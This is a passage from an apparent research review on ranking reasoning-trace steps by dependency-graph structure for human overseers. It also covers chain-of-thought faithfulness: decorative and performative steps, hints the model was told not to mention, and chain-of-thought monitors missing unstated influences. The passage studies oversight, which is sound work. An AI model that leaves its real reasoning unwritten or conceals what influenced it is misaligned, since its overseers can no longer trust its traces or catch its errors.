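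But the number of supporting sets, like the number of paths, can grow exponentially. If a model works out thirty necessary results in two ways each, the answer has over a billion supporting sets. *HOLogicBench* (2026) shows this growth in a benchmark of 1,379 formally verified logic problems, with minimal sufficient derivations for each answer. The problems average 33 reasoning steps and 192 reasoning paths, while those in one category average only 19 steps but 788 paths.

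An overseer who only wants the necessary steps doesn't need this list, because the one-pass method finds them directly. Exact Birnbaum scores can take exponential time to compute in the worst case. *BDDs Strike Back* computes them with binary decision diagrams, which split the problem on one component at a time, as in the calculation for S6, and store repeated cases once. For a long trace, it may be simpler to estimate the scores by simulation. A program can mark steps as sound or unsound at random, check whether a complete derivation survives, and repeat this a few thousand times.

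### What annotators would have to add

The method needs each step's premises to be grouped. For S8 the annotator would list one group of three, and for S7 two groups of one. This is a small change to the output format, but most current annotation schemes don't support it. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* uses a flat list of premises with a confidence for each. That list can't show whether S7 needs both S5 and S6, even when confidence that it uses both is high.

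Banfi and colleagues label each pair of steps separately, which makes the grouping harder to recover because the grouping is a property of the whole set. Judging pairs separately also produces more false edges. Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-4o find the premises of each step in correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Judging each pair, instead of naming all of a step's premises at once, lowered its precision from 89% to 75% and raised its recall from 94% to 99%. The models often labeled indirect dependencies as direct.

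Labels on individual edges would not be enough either. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* points out that a step can be strictly necessary to later steps, merely helpful, or useless. Neither S5 nor S6 is strictly necessary to S7, so an annotator might label both edges "helpful", but those labels would not record that S7 needs at least one of the two steps.

Two schemes do record joint premises. Mukherjee and colleagues define a step's premises as a minimal set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it, and *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* uses a directed hypergraph built on a similar definition. Annotators seem able to follow such instructions. In the second study, three recent models drew graphs of the same mathematics solutions, and the average edge F1 between pairs of models was 0.92 to 0.95. The task was easier than annotating an ordinary trace because the solutions followed a fixed template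 and the prompt asked for three to ten major steps where possible.

Both schemes record only one set per step, so the annotator has to leave out either S5 or S6. Every step that still has a path to the answer then appears necessary.

It is unclear whether current models could also label the alternatives reliably. Wu and colleagues asked models to find as many different proofs as possible for 900 problems, each with 2 to 19 valid proofs. The models tended to commit early to one route, and they missed more alternatives as the proofs got deeper. But recognising two derivations that are already in a trace should be easier than inventing them. Lee and colleagues already have a separate label for a step that reaches an earlier conclusion independently, which is close to what the method needs.

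A logic solver could help classify S5 and S6 by testing whether S7 still follows when each is removed in turn. Wu and colleagues used a language model to translate proof steps into formal logic and a solver to check them. The better of their two versions agreed with human experts on 98.8% of steps, compared with 77% to 87% for language models acting as judges. Steps in ordinary traces are less formal, so the translation would probably be less accurate. The number of tests should be manageable, since the graphs Lee and colleagues drew were sparse.

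Some cases are ambiguous even to a careful reader. If S7 means "the fuel costs 20", either calculation is enough. If it means "the two calculations agree", it needs both, and all eight steps become necessary. When in doubt, it is safer to mark premises as joint, because wasting one check on a redundant step is better than risking missing the error in a necessary one.

A checker can also use the premise sets to decide what to read alongside each step. Mukherjee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B classify the steps of incorrect grade-school solutions. Its average accuracy was 58% when it read everything up to the step, and 75% when it first identified the premises and then judged the step using only those. For accumulation errors, accuracy rose from 12% to 58%. False alarms also increased, as accuracy on correct steps fell from 97% to 89%.

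### When nearly every step is necessary

A terse trace has little redundancy. Without the check in S6, all seven remaining steps of the van-hire trace would be necessary and would have the same Birnbaum importance. The short solutions in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* are similar. Steps with no path to the answer contained only about 9% of Qwen3-4B's tokens on each of two mathematics datasets. An overseer who could check only a tenth of the steps in such a trace would get almost no help from knowing which ones are necessary.

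The necessity test does at least remove redundant steps, which Banfi and colleagues found to be common in long traces. There is also some evidence that discarding steps with no path to the answer is safe. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* removed these steps and had the models answer again, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.5 percentage points in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. That is an average over many problems, so an individual discarded step might still have mattered. The experiment also didn't cover redundant checks like S6, which do have a path to the answer.

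Birnbaum importance can rank the remaining steps if some are less reliable than others. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) gives an example of three components that must all work and have reliabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. The first is the least reliable and has the highest importance, 0.99 × 0.96 = 0.950, while the second has the lowest, 0.912. These differences are small, and an overseer would probably do better to weight each step's necessity directly by its chance of error. Either way, someone has to estimate that chance, because the graph doesn't contain it.

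## What the structure of a trace has been shown to predict

Researchers have used the structure of thousands of real traces, mostly to predict whether a trace ends in the right answer. Some have also used it to identify steps the model could do without. An overseer who can check only a few steps needs to find the step that is wrong or that decides the answer. This is harder, and few experiments have tested whether structure helps.

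### Predicting whether the answer is right

Longer traces end in wrong answers more often, so length alone is a fair predictor of correctness. In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a simple classifier only the length of each trace. It separated right from wrong answers with an average accuracy of 69%, compared with 50% for guessing, so 69% is the baseline that a predictor based on structure has to beat.

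Their own method turns each trace into a tree. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, outlines the main steps. A program splits the trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and DeepSeek-V3 matches each piece to the outline and labels it as continuing the previous piece, exploring, backtracking or verifying. When the trace returns to an earlier point in the outline, the tree gets a new branch. A graph neural network, a classifier that combines information from connected nodes, then predicts whether the answer is right.

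Jiang and colleagues tested five reasoning models on four benchmarks, using 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers for each model on each benchmark. The table shows prediction accuracy averaged over the five models.

| Benchmark | Length only | Tree | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 73.1% | 78.4% | 5.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 65.0% | 69.8% | 4.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 80.6% | 81.6% | 1.1 |
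| MMLU-Pro (questions in many subjects) | 60.0% | 72.5% | 12.5 |

In a further test on all four benchmarks together, the average gain from structure was 5.63 percentage points. Gains were largest where trace length was least informative. Individual gains ranged from 0.05 points for DeepSeek-R1 on programming to 15.21 points for Grok-3-mini on MMLU-Pro.

A node in a tree has only one parent. A tree of the van-hire trace could therefore connect S8 to the rental, the insurance or the fuel cost, but not to all three. Banfi and colleagues use a dependency graph for each trace instead. Their network never sees the text. It gets each step's position, its numbers of incoming and outgoing edges and some simple combinations of these, along with the type and strength that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each edge. GPT-5 Mini, which had access to the expected solution, supplied the verdict on each answer. These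 are the accuracies on GPQA:

| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | Tree | Dependency graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The graph has the highest accuracy for all three models, but it beats the tree by only about two points. For the first model, the graph's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across 11 different splits of 545 traces into training and test sets.

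#### How much of the gain comes from the connections

Banfi and colleagues also removed parts of the input to see which ones mattered. These results are for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full graph | 70.5% |
| Averaged node and edge features, with no information passed between nodes | 68.4% |
| Connections and strengths, without edge types | 66.1% |
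| Steps in order, without edges | 66.1% |
| Length only | 65.9% |
| Summary counts of size, density and degree | 60.5% |

The third row matters most for centrality. Betweenness, PageRank and path counts normally ignore edge types, and without the types the classifier did no better than one that saw the steps in order with no edges, and barely better than length. Much of the gain seems to come from labels such as "inference" and "background", which the annotator assigns by reading the steps. (Adding the meaning of the steps directly, through sentence embeddings, lowered accuracy to 64.8%. With so few traces to train on, the likeliest explanation is overfitting.)

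The labels have been checked only on a small sample. Two people, one of them an author, and a Claude model independently labelled 95 pairs of steps from three traces. Llama's label matched the majority label for 85.3% of the pairs, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82. That is good agreement for an 8-billion-parameter model. But the majority found a relation in three of the 19 pairs that Llama had labelled unrelated. An average trace has nearly 2,000 pairs, so even a much lower miss rate could leave out dozens of edges.

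Accuracy can also overstate a classifier's performance when right and wrong answers are not equally common. In a separate analysis, Banfi and colleagues reported macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight. It was 62.0% for the smaller DeepSeek model but only 51.5% for MiMo. Tossing a coin would score just under 50% on most mixtures of right and wrong answers. A classifier trained on the smaller DeepSeek model's traces scored 50.0% on MiMo's. An overseer would probably have to retrain the classifier for each model, and for some models it might not be worth the effort.

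#### Hard questions or bad reasoning

These classifiers may partly be recognising hard questions. Jiang and colleagues trained the same kind of network to tell which of two benchmarks a trace came from, and it was right 84% of the time, so the shape of a trace depends on the kind of question. GPQA's main set has only 448 questions, so their 2,000 responses per model must include several attempts at the same questions. If some of these attempts were in the training data and others in the test data, the classifier could have learned the typical shape of a trace for each question the model usually gets wrong.

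*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* compares traces for the same question. Ten models each wrote 16 traces for each of 300 mathematics questions and 198 science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew a graph of each trace and coloured the steps in failed attempts, meaning abandoned lines of reasoning. For each trace, the researchers calculated the share of steps in failed attempts, subtracted the average for that question, and correlated the result with correctness. Traces with a smaller share were more often correct for all ten models on both sets of questions. Trace length and the amount of reviewing predicted correctness less consistently, and Claude 3.7 was actually more accurate on mathematics when it reviewed more.

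The share of failed steps also helped choose between attempts. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Picking the attempt with the smallest share raised accuracy by roughly 5–13% over a random pick. Claude 3.7 drew all the graphs without access to the correct answers, and it was the weakest of the ten models at mathematics, so it probably wasn't just solving the problems itself.

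But this measure depends on content as well as structure, because Claude had to read the steps to decide which attempts had failed. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* also tested a similar measure based only on structure, the share of steps on any path from the problem to the answer, and the average number of steps downstream of each node. These and the other graph measures had much weaker links to correctness, mostly in mathematics. Measuring the share of failed attempts also can't reveal a mistake that the model never noticed. The share is zero for both wrong versions of the van-hire trace, and it would be zero for a correct version too.

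Trained classifiers can choose between attempts too. Banfi and colleagues had the smaller DeepSeek model answer MMLU-Pro questions five times each. Their classifier's choice was right 54.5% of the time, compared with 43.2% for a random choice and 50.8% for the choice of a reward model that scored the text. A perfect choice would have been right 68.3% of the time. Combining the classifier with the entropy of the model's next-token predictions raised its accuracy to 56.1%. Jiang and colleagues had a similar result on difficult programming problems. Using their trees to choose among ten attempts beat choosing the shortest attempt by about five points for both models they tried.

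#### Centrality as a measure of confidence

*All Roads Lead to Rome* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the centrality literature, but it pools several traces into one graph and scores the answers. Edges connect consecutive steps within a trace and steps with the same meaning in different traces. Identical answers share a node. The simplest baseline is a vote, in which an answer's confidence is the share of traces that reach it. This ranks the answer nodes by their number of incoming edges.

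One of the three proposed methods replaces that number with Katz centrality, so longer routes to an answer also count. Another counts the paths from the question to each answer. The third merges equivalent steps, weights each merged step by the number of original steps it contains, and multiplies the weights along each path.

Suppose three attempts at the van-hire problem each state the rental, the insurance and their sum before giving an answer. All three agree on the rental. Two put the insurance at 12 and reach 152, while the other puts it at 36 and reaches 176. If the answer nodes have a weight of 1, the path to 152 scores 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 and the path to 176 scores 3 × 1 × 1 = 3. The confidence in 152 is 12/15, or 80%, compared with 67% from a vote. Agreement on the intermediate steps counts as extra evidence, which makes sense if the attempts tend to make different mistakes. But if two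 of the three had misread the insurance in the same way, the wrong answer would have received 80% confidence.

The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on mathematics, science and formal logic. The table gives the AUROC (how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones), averaged over the six combinations of model and subject.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Vote | 75.6% |
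| Katz centrality | 79.6% |
| Path count | 81.9% |
| Weighted path count | 82.8% |

Zhang and colleagues highlight a larger improvement for Gemma on mathematics, from 60.9% to 81.5%. The lower figure comes from asking the model whether its answer is true. The vote is a fairer comparison because, like their method, it uses repeated attempts, and it scored 75.3% on the same test.

The scores then determined when Llama reconsidered its answer. On mathematics, reconsidering only the 15% of answers with the lowest confidence raised accuracy from 49.8% to 54.3%, slightly above the 53.0% from reconsidering every answer. The gain depends on recognising equivalent steps correctly, since a false match between two traces creates paths that neither contains.

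The evidence that structure predicts correctness is fairly good. Several teams have found the effect, using different kinds of graph and well over a dozen models. The effect is modest, and some of it probably reflects the difficulty of the question or the annotator's reading of the text. An overseer could reasonably use structure to decide which traces to inspect.

### Finding steps the model could do without

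Banfi and colleagues trained a second network to classify individual steps as relevant, redundant or irrelevant, using labels from GPT-5 Mini. On traces from the 14-billion-parameter model, it correctly identified 66.5% of the redundant steps and 65.2% of the relevant ones. Less than 1% of steps were irrelevant, so guessing between the other two labels would score about 50%.

The network's classifications are informative, but they are a weak basis for action. In a trace with 30 relevant and 30 redundant steps, an overseer who skipped every step the network classified as redundant would skip about 20 of the redundant steps and 10 of the relevant ones, any of which could contain the mistake.

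Deletion experiments remove steps from a trace and measure the effect on the answer, rather than comparing a score with a judge's labels. In *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, a language model builds one DAG per trace and marks each step as progress or review (checking or restating earlier work). The method deletes a review step if it has fewer than two downstream steps or is in the last tenth of the graph by depth.

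Across 3,335 traces, pruning reduced the average graph from 27.8 nodes to 15.6 and the text by 31%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then answered 1,000 of the questions eight times each, using different versions of the trace. Its accuracy was 98.95% with the full trace, 93.70% with the pruned one, and 73.60% with a trace truncated to the same length.

The rule clearly outperforms truncation, but truncation is a weak baseline because it removes a whole stretch of the argument. Deleting the same number of review steps at random would have been a better control. The drop of about five points shows that some of the deleted steps mattered.

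In the van-hire trace, the rule would keep the redundant check, S6, because it has three downstream nodes and isn't near the end. But it would delete a last-minute remark such as "the insurance figure looks high", since only the answer could come after it. That may be acceptable for training a model to write less, but it would be a bad way to prepare a trace for an overseer.

#### Deleting steps by attention

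Two other studies include the missing comparison with random deletion, but they rank steps by attention instead of graph position. In *CRISP*, Lan, Dai and Li (2026) scored each step by the attention it receives from the marker that ends the model's reasoning. They removed high-scoring, low-scoring or random steps from mathematics traces and measured the perplexity of the final answer, which rises as the answer becomes less probable to the model. Removing high-scoring steps raised perplexity sharply, removing low-scoring steps had little effect, and removing random steps fell in between.

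This pattern is encouraging, but perplexity doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. A step may also receive attention because it states the result. Removing S8 from the van-hire trace would probably make 176 much less likely, even though S8 is a correct addition and the mistake is in S2.

Lan and colleagues then used these scores, together with the probability of the correct answer, to condense traces for training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the condensed traces solved 70.6% of competition mathematics problems, down from 87.4% before training. Accuracy was 84.2% when another language model repaired the gaps in the traces before training. Selecting the important steps evidently did not preserve the reasoning that connected them.

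*ThoughtFold* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares trained models to test its method against random choice. The method takes a correct trace, shortens it from the end for as long as the model can still answer correctly, and then tries removing the remaining steps that receive the least attention from the answer. Training rewards the model for preferring the shorter traces that still lead to a correct answer. The table gives averages over five benchmarks for Qwen3-8B.

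| How the method removes steps inside the trace | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest attention first | 79.0% | 5,874 |
| Random | 77.9% | 6,511 |
| No internal removal | 78.7% | 6,628 |

Attention beats random choice by about one point of accuracy and a tenth of the length. The gap may understate the value of attention, because the method checks the answer after every removal and so catches many bad random choices. Still, the gap is small, which fits the finding by Nikankin and colleagues that deleting steps in random order, with a similar check, worked nearly as well as more careful orders.

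The evidence is strong that long traces contain a lot of removable text, but only moderate that graph structure is a good way to find it. Either way, pruning only gives an overseer a shorter list of steps to search.

### Finding the wrong or decisive step

Banfi and colleagues also trained their step-level network to find hallucinated steps. They use "hallucinated" for an error within a step, such as a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim, so the term would cover both mistakes in the van-hire trace. The network detected only 7.9% of the steps that GPT-5 Mini had marked as hallucinated, and 7.0% of those it had marked as partly hallucinated.

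They interpret this as a limit of structure, which fits the van-hire trace, where a wrong figure leaves the graph unchanged. But the 7.9% figure may understate how well structure predicts errors. If errors are rare, a network can do well in training by labelling almost every step correct, and it will miss most errors even if it gives them slightly higher error scores than correct steps. An overseer wants a ranking of steps, and the percentage of errors recognised doesn't measure how good that ranking was.

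They did find one structural sign of error. When they rearranged each trace so that premises came before the steps that use them, wrong steps were about 7% more likely than correct ones to come up before all their premises were available. This kind of conflict can arise only where merging repeated steps has created a cycle, so the measure may partly reflect results that the model kept returning to, perhaps because it doubted them, and not only a tendency to jump to conclusions.

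#### What the highlighted steps explain

The study used GNNExplainer to identify which steps mattered to the classifier's prediction. The tool looks for a small set of nodes that is enough to preserve the classifier's output. When the classifier correctly predicted that an answer was right, the important steps were mostly in the first 20–25% of the trace, where the model was setting up the problem and planning. When it correctly predicted that an answer was wrong, they were nearer the middle and tended to have many incoming edges. Banfi and colleagues describe these as overloaded steps that combine several lines of reasoning.

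GNNExplainer explains the classifier rather than the language model that wrote the trace, so its results don't show that an overseer should inspect the plan and the busiest merge nodes. If wrong answers tend to come from long, tangled traces, the classifier can learn to associate crowded merge nodes with failure, and the tool will highlight those nodes regardless of where the mistake is. In the van-hire trace, S8 has more incoming edges than any other step, but its addition is correct in both versions. Banfi and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern doesn't establish that the highlighted steps cause the error.

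The emphasis on early steps has a similar problem. Each step's relative position is one of the classifier's inputs, and it accounted for 54.9% of total feature importance in correct traces, compared with 22.8% in incorrect ones. The classifier may be using position as a summary of the whole trace. Bogdan and colleagues resampled the language model itself and found that planning sentences had high counterfactual importance, which is encouraging, but that result has to be judged separately.

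Jiang and colleagues applied the same tool to their trees and examined 100 wrong responses. They describe four patterns: too many branches from one node, too many thoughts about one step, a long run with hardly any branching, and a jump over several steps. Since both heavy and light branching can be a bad sign, it's hard to turn these patterns into a rule about where to look. They also found wrong answers in traces with good structure, where the model had misread the problem or made a calculation mistake. The insurance error in S2 is of this kind.

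#### Abandoned attempts that still affect the answer

The strongest causal evidence comes from deleting failed attempts, and it poses a difficulty for centrality methods. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* took 240 mathematics traces that had ended in wrong answers and cut each one off just after a failed attempt. The model then continued each trace eight times with the failed attempt left in, eight times with it deleted, and eight times with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

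| Model and attempt | Attempt kept | Attempt deleted | Summary instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed attempt | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed attempt | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed attempt | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed attempt | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting abandoned attempts from the text raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. These attempts score zero on search path count and on PageRank restarted at the answer, so an overseer relying on either score would ignore steps that were making the model more likely to fail.

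Deleting the attempt also returns the model to an earlier point in a trace that is known to end badly, and this earlier start may account for some of the improvement. A control that deleted an equally long successful stretch would help separate the two effects. The summaries offer a partial check, because they take the model back just as far. For GPT-oss-120B's first failed attempt, the summary improved results by only 1.5 points, compared with 8.4 for deletion, so the earlier start can't fully explain the improvement there. In the other three cases, the summary worked nearly as well as deletion.

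The traces behind this result had all gone wrong, so it is compatible with the finding in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* that deleting steps with no path to the answer usually makes little difference. Disconnected steps may be safe to skip in most traces but still be the main thing to read in one that has gone wrong.

#### Direct comparisons

A direct test would compute centrality scores for the steps of real traces and compare them with resampled importance or labelled errors. The closest experiments for resampled importance, by Dong and colleagues and by Bogdan and colleagues, use the model's attention instead of a dependency graph.

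For dependency graphs drawn from the text, the nearest equivalent with labelled errors is the hallucination test by Banfi and colleagues, in which structure did badly. Their network used position and degree, so betweenness, PageRank or path counts might still do better, and the test didn't cover the necessity scores. The evidence that structure can find the wrong or decisive step is therefore weak, and for most of the scores it consists of worked examples and indirect results.

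Much of the material for a better test already exists. Mukherjee and colleagues have incorrect solutions with the faulty steps labelled, and Bogdan and colleagues have 20 traces in which each sentence's importance was estimated by resampling. Someone could draw dependency graphs for both collections and rank the steps by each score. The comparison should include a random ranking and one based only on position, and it should use graphs from at least two annotators.

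## When the written steps are not the computation

A dependency graph drawn from the text shows which steps the trace presents as depending on which others, but the model may have reached its answer in some other way. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Any mismatch between the two carries over to scores computed from the graph, even if the annotator reads the trace perfectly.

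An overseer who wants to learn from a trace why the model gave its answer needs the trace to reflect the model's actual computation. Checking whether the written derivation is sound does not require this, because an invalid step makes the derivation unsound whether or not the model relied on it.

### How the graph and the computation can differ

Suppose that in the first version of the van-hire trace, the model has settled on a fuel cost of 20 before it writes S4 and S5. Those two steps are then decorative: they appear in the trace but don't contribute to the model's computation. They still get credit in the centrality scores. Both are on the global main path, for example, so an overseer who follows that path will use two checks on them.

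A step in the model's computation can also be missing from the text. The misreading in S2 probably comes from an unwritten assumption that all hire charges are per day. That assumption is arguably the real mistake, but it has no node in the graph, so no centrality score can rank it.

Sometimes every step is present and contributes to the computation, but the text gives the wrong source for one of them. The trace presents the total in S8 as using the insurance figure from S2, but the model might have used the price in the problem instead. If so, the graph has an edge from S2 to S8 where the computation had one from P to S8, which overstates S2's influence.

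### Patching the stated steps

Activation patching tests whether a dependency stated in the written steps holds inside the model. A researcher runs the model on two slightly different problems, copies its internal activity at a chosen place from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes.

In the second version of the van-hire trace, the insurance is 12 and the total is 142. If the problem had set the insurance at 20, S2 would have read 20. The researcher copies the activity for that "20" over the activity for the "12" and lets the model continue. A total of 150 would show that the model used the content of S2, while 142 would suggest that it got the insurance figure elsewhere. Predicting the new total in advance matters because a change to some other number might only mean that the patch had disrupted the model.

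Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran this test on chains of lookups. Each problem lists facts about made-up words and asks the model to follow two to six of them (the hops) in order, writing down each intermediate result. A step counted as load-bearing if the patch switched the final answer to the predicted one. They also made the same substitutions by editing the step's text, which is the more common test.

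| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Text editing, all problems | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Activation patching, all problems | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Activation patching, 2 hops | 75–79% | 68.4% |
| Activation patching, 6 hops | 75–79% | 29.7% |

The controls gave the expected results. For the larger model, copying the same activity into a random position produced the predicted answer only 11.3% of the time, and patching after the model had answered had no effect. Among the steps that underwent both tests, 111 passed only the text edit and 14 passed only the patch.

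Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness. An edit shows only that the model can use a step when it reads the altered text, not that it used the step in the original run. But some of the gap between the editing and patching results may arise because a patch replaces the model's activity at one layer, while an edit replaces the word itself. Even patching the underlying fact in the prompt, which the researchers treat as the upper limit, succeeded only 83% of the time, less often than text editing.

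The result for the larger model is fairly reassuring, since about three quarters of its stated steps carried their content into the answer. But the task is very narrow. Every step is necessary, nothing appears twice, and the made-up words stop the model from answering from memory. The researchers also used only runs with a correct answer in the right format, which excluded more than half of the smaller model's runs. In an ordinary trace, a model has many more ways to obtain a figure without using the step that states it, so the rate could be much lower.

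### Decorative steps on easy questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested more familiar kinds of question. They took written solutions that had reached the right answer, put an error into one step, cut off everything after it and had the model continue. The error was a changed number, a reversed conclusion or a confident assertion of the wrong answer. If the model still reached the right answer, the written step had not determined it. The table shows how often the continuation reached a wrong answer.

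| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Errors spread more often on tasks where a model was less accurate. This holds even for R1-Distill, the only reasoning model of the three, which was most accurate on MMLU and least accurate on BIG-Bench Hard. For R1-Distill, though, Jia and Mu edited a different kind of text, the solution it wrote after its reasoning trace, so its low rates don't show that the trace has no effect on its answers.

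The first comparison is confounded because only the grade-school problems originally received numerical errors. Jia and Mu therefore put numerical errors into a set of harder arithmetic problems, and Gemma's continuations went wrong 64.5% of the time. Within MMLU, where the format is the same throughout, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. When two people labelled a random sample by hand, the rates were 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, which were lower than the rates from the automatic labels but in the same order.

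The study is good evidence that models often recover from errors on easy questions, but weaker evidence that they didn't use the original steps. A model that reads "3 days at 40 is 150" may notice the error and recalculate without comment, even though it would have used the 120 if the step had been correct. Jia and Mu tried to separate ignored errors from corrected ones using a language model, but the share of successful recoveries it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on its instructions.

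The position of an error also mattered. An error a quarter of the way through a solution led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for an error three quarters of the way through. This mildly supports scores that favour steps on which a lot of later work depends, and it counts against PageRank restarted at the answer, which favours late steps. Part of the effect arises because an early error leaves more text in which further mistakes can occur.

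### Reasoning after the answer is settled

A trace can also be performative, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were working something out after it has settled on an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks. After each step, they converted the model's hidden states into probabilities for the next word. They took a probability above 0.3 for the correct answer as a sign that the model had committed to it, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text yet.

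The two signs agreed at only 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement depended mostly on the benchmark, ranging from 91.4% for Llama-3.1-8B on a symbolic logic task to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task. The researchers sorted the mismatches into overlapping types. In the most common type, 58.0% of cases, the model continued reasoning while its internal commitment hardly changed.

If these steps do not contribute to the answer, changing or removing them should not reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues replaced the text of these steps with text from elsewhere, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced accuracy more. They also cut traces short at one of these steps, and accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step. The second test is less informative, because a random cut can fall before the model has worked out the answer.

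The 58.0% is a share of the mismatches, not of all steps, and probably shouldn't be read as the share of reasoning that is empty. The definition also covers any mismatched step where the internal reading barely moves, so it may include steps where the text had already mentioned the right answer but the reading stayed low. The method tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model committed to a wrong one. In the van-hire trace, it would track 152 and show no commitment, even if the model had settled on 176 right after S2.

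Still, the tests suggest that some steps with a clear place in the argument contribute nothing to the answer, and an annotator would have trouble spotting them. When Li and colleagues asked language models to classify the mismatches from the text alone, the models put 82% of the inspected cases into a different category.

#### Whether difficulty makes steps more useful

Jia and Mu found that written steps constrain the answer more on harder tasks, while Li and colleagues found that the most common mismatch on both easy and hard benchmarks was reasoning that continued after the model had committed to an answer. Both findings could be right, since a model might depend on several of its written steps to solve a hard problem and then add a long stretch of unnecessary text.

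The conflict with the lookup study is more serious. Qwen3-1.7B's steps became less influential as the chains got longer, the opposite of what Jia and Mu report. Patching doesn't explain this, because the model's text-editing score also fell. That score was 9 to 19 points higher than the patching score at every length, so it must have dropped from at least 77% at two hops to at most 49% at six.

A more likely explanation is that the studies count different outcomes. Jia and Mu count any wrong answer after an error, which a struggling model can easily produce. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count only the answer that follows from the altered step, which a struggling model may fail to reach. A longer chain of lookups is also a different kind of difficulty from an unfamiliar subject. For now, an overseer has no general rule for how far to trust the steps on hard problems, and would have to test each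 model on each kind of task.

### Measuring the gap with a dependency graph

Although the graph has been in doubt so far, it can also serve as a standard for comparison. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* compares the dependencies in the text with the model's predictive dependence, which is how much earlier steps affect the model's predictions of later ones. The calculation for a single step has three parts.

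1. Record the model's predictions for the step with the problem and all earlier steps in view.
2. Hide every earlier step except the premises listed in the graph, and measure how far the predictions move. Call this D₁.
3. Hide the premises too, leaving only the problem, and measure the further change. Call this D₂.

The step's unfaithfulness is

D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

This measure is the share of a step's dependence on earlier text that its listed premises don't account for. Calculating it for S8 would mean comparing the model's predictions of the total when it sees the whole trace, when it sees only the rental, the insurance and the fuel cost from S7, and when it sees only the problem. Adding up D₁ and D₂ over all steps gives a score for the whole trace.

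For Qwen3-30B on three datasets, the listed premises missed only 3–5% of the final answer's dependence, but 18–26% of the dependence across the whole trace. If these figures are typical, a graph drawn from the text shows what the last step depends on fairly accurately, but is less accurate for the middle steps, which an overseer most needs to rank.

The researchers tested the score by giving the model hints and telling it not to mention them. One hint was the model's own earlier answer with an expert's endorsement. It raised the unfaithfulness score for the answer from 3.1% to 5.0% on competition mathematics and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set. Another hint, an outline of the solution, mainly raised the score for the whole trace, from 26.0% to 32.8% on multi-hop questions but only from 17.7% to 18.9% on competition mathematics. The score therefore gives some indication of where the hidden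 influence entered. But these are averages over many questions, and differences this small would seldom let an overseer say that a particular trace concealed something.

High unfaithfulness at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but neither score was consistently related to correctness. Using these scores instead of centrality would therefore do little to help an overseer find mistakes.

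The method can also miss a wrongly attributed step. S5, S6 and S7 all give the fuel cost as 20, so if the model took the figure for S8 from S5, hiding S5 would change nothing as long as S7 was still visible. The problem also stays visible throughout, so a model that ignored its steps and worked only from the problem would show very little dependence on those steps for the ratio to divide. The ratio could then look acceptable even though the model had used none of the trace.

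Calculating the score requires the model's probabilities for every possible token in several versions of the context, and a capable language model to draw the graph. The researchers considered the score too compute-intensive to train on directly, so they used substitutes that require less compute.

### Steps that never reach the page

Omission is harder to deal with, because the overseer has nothing to check. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, measured how often it happens when nobody has asked the model to hide anything. They added an irrelevant detail to a task, such as a remark that one of two airlines had been criticised for its labour practices, and selected the cases in which the detail changed what the model did. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the reasoning and judged whether the detail had influenced the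 model. The monitor was told which detail to look for, an advantage that no centrality score has.

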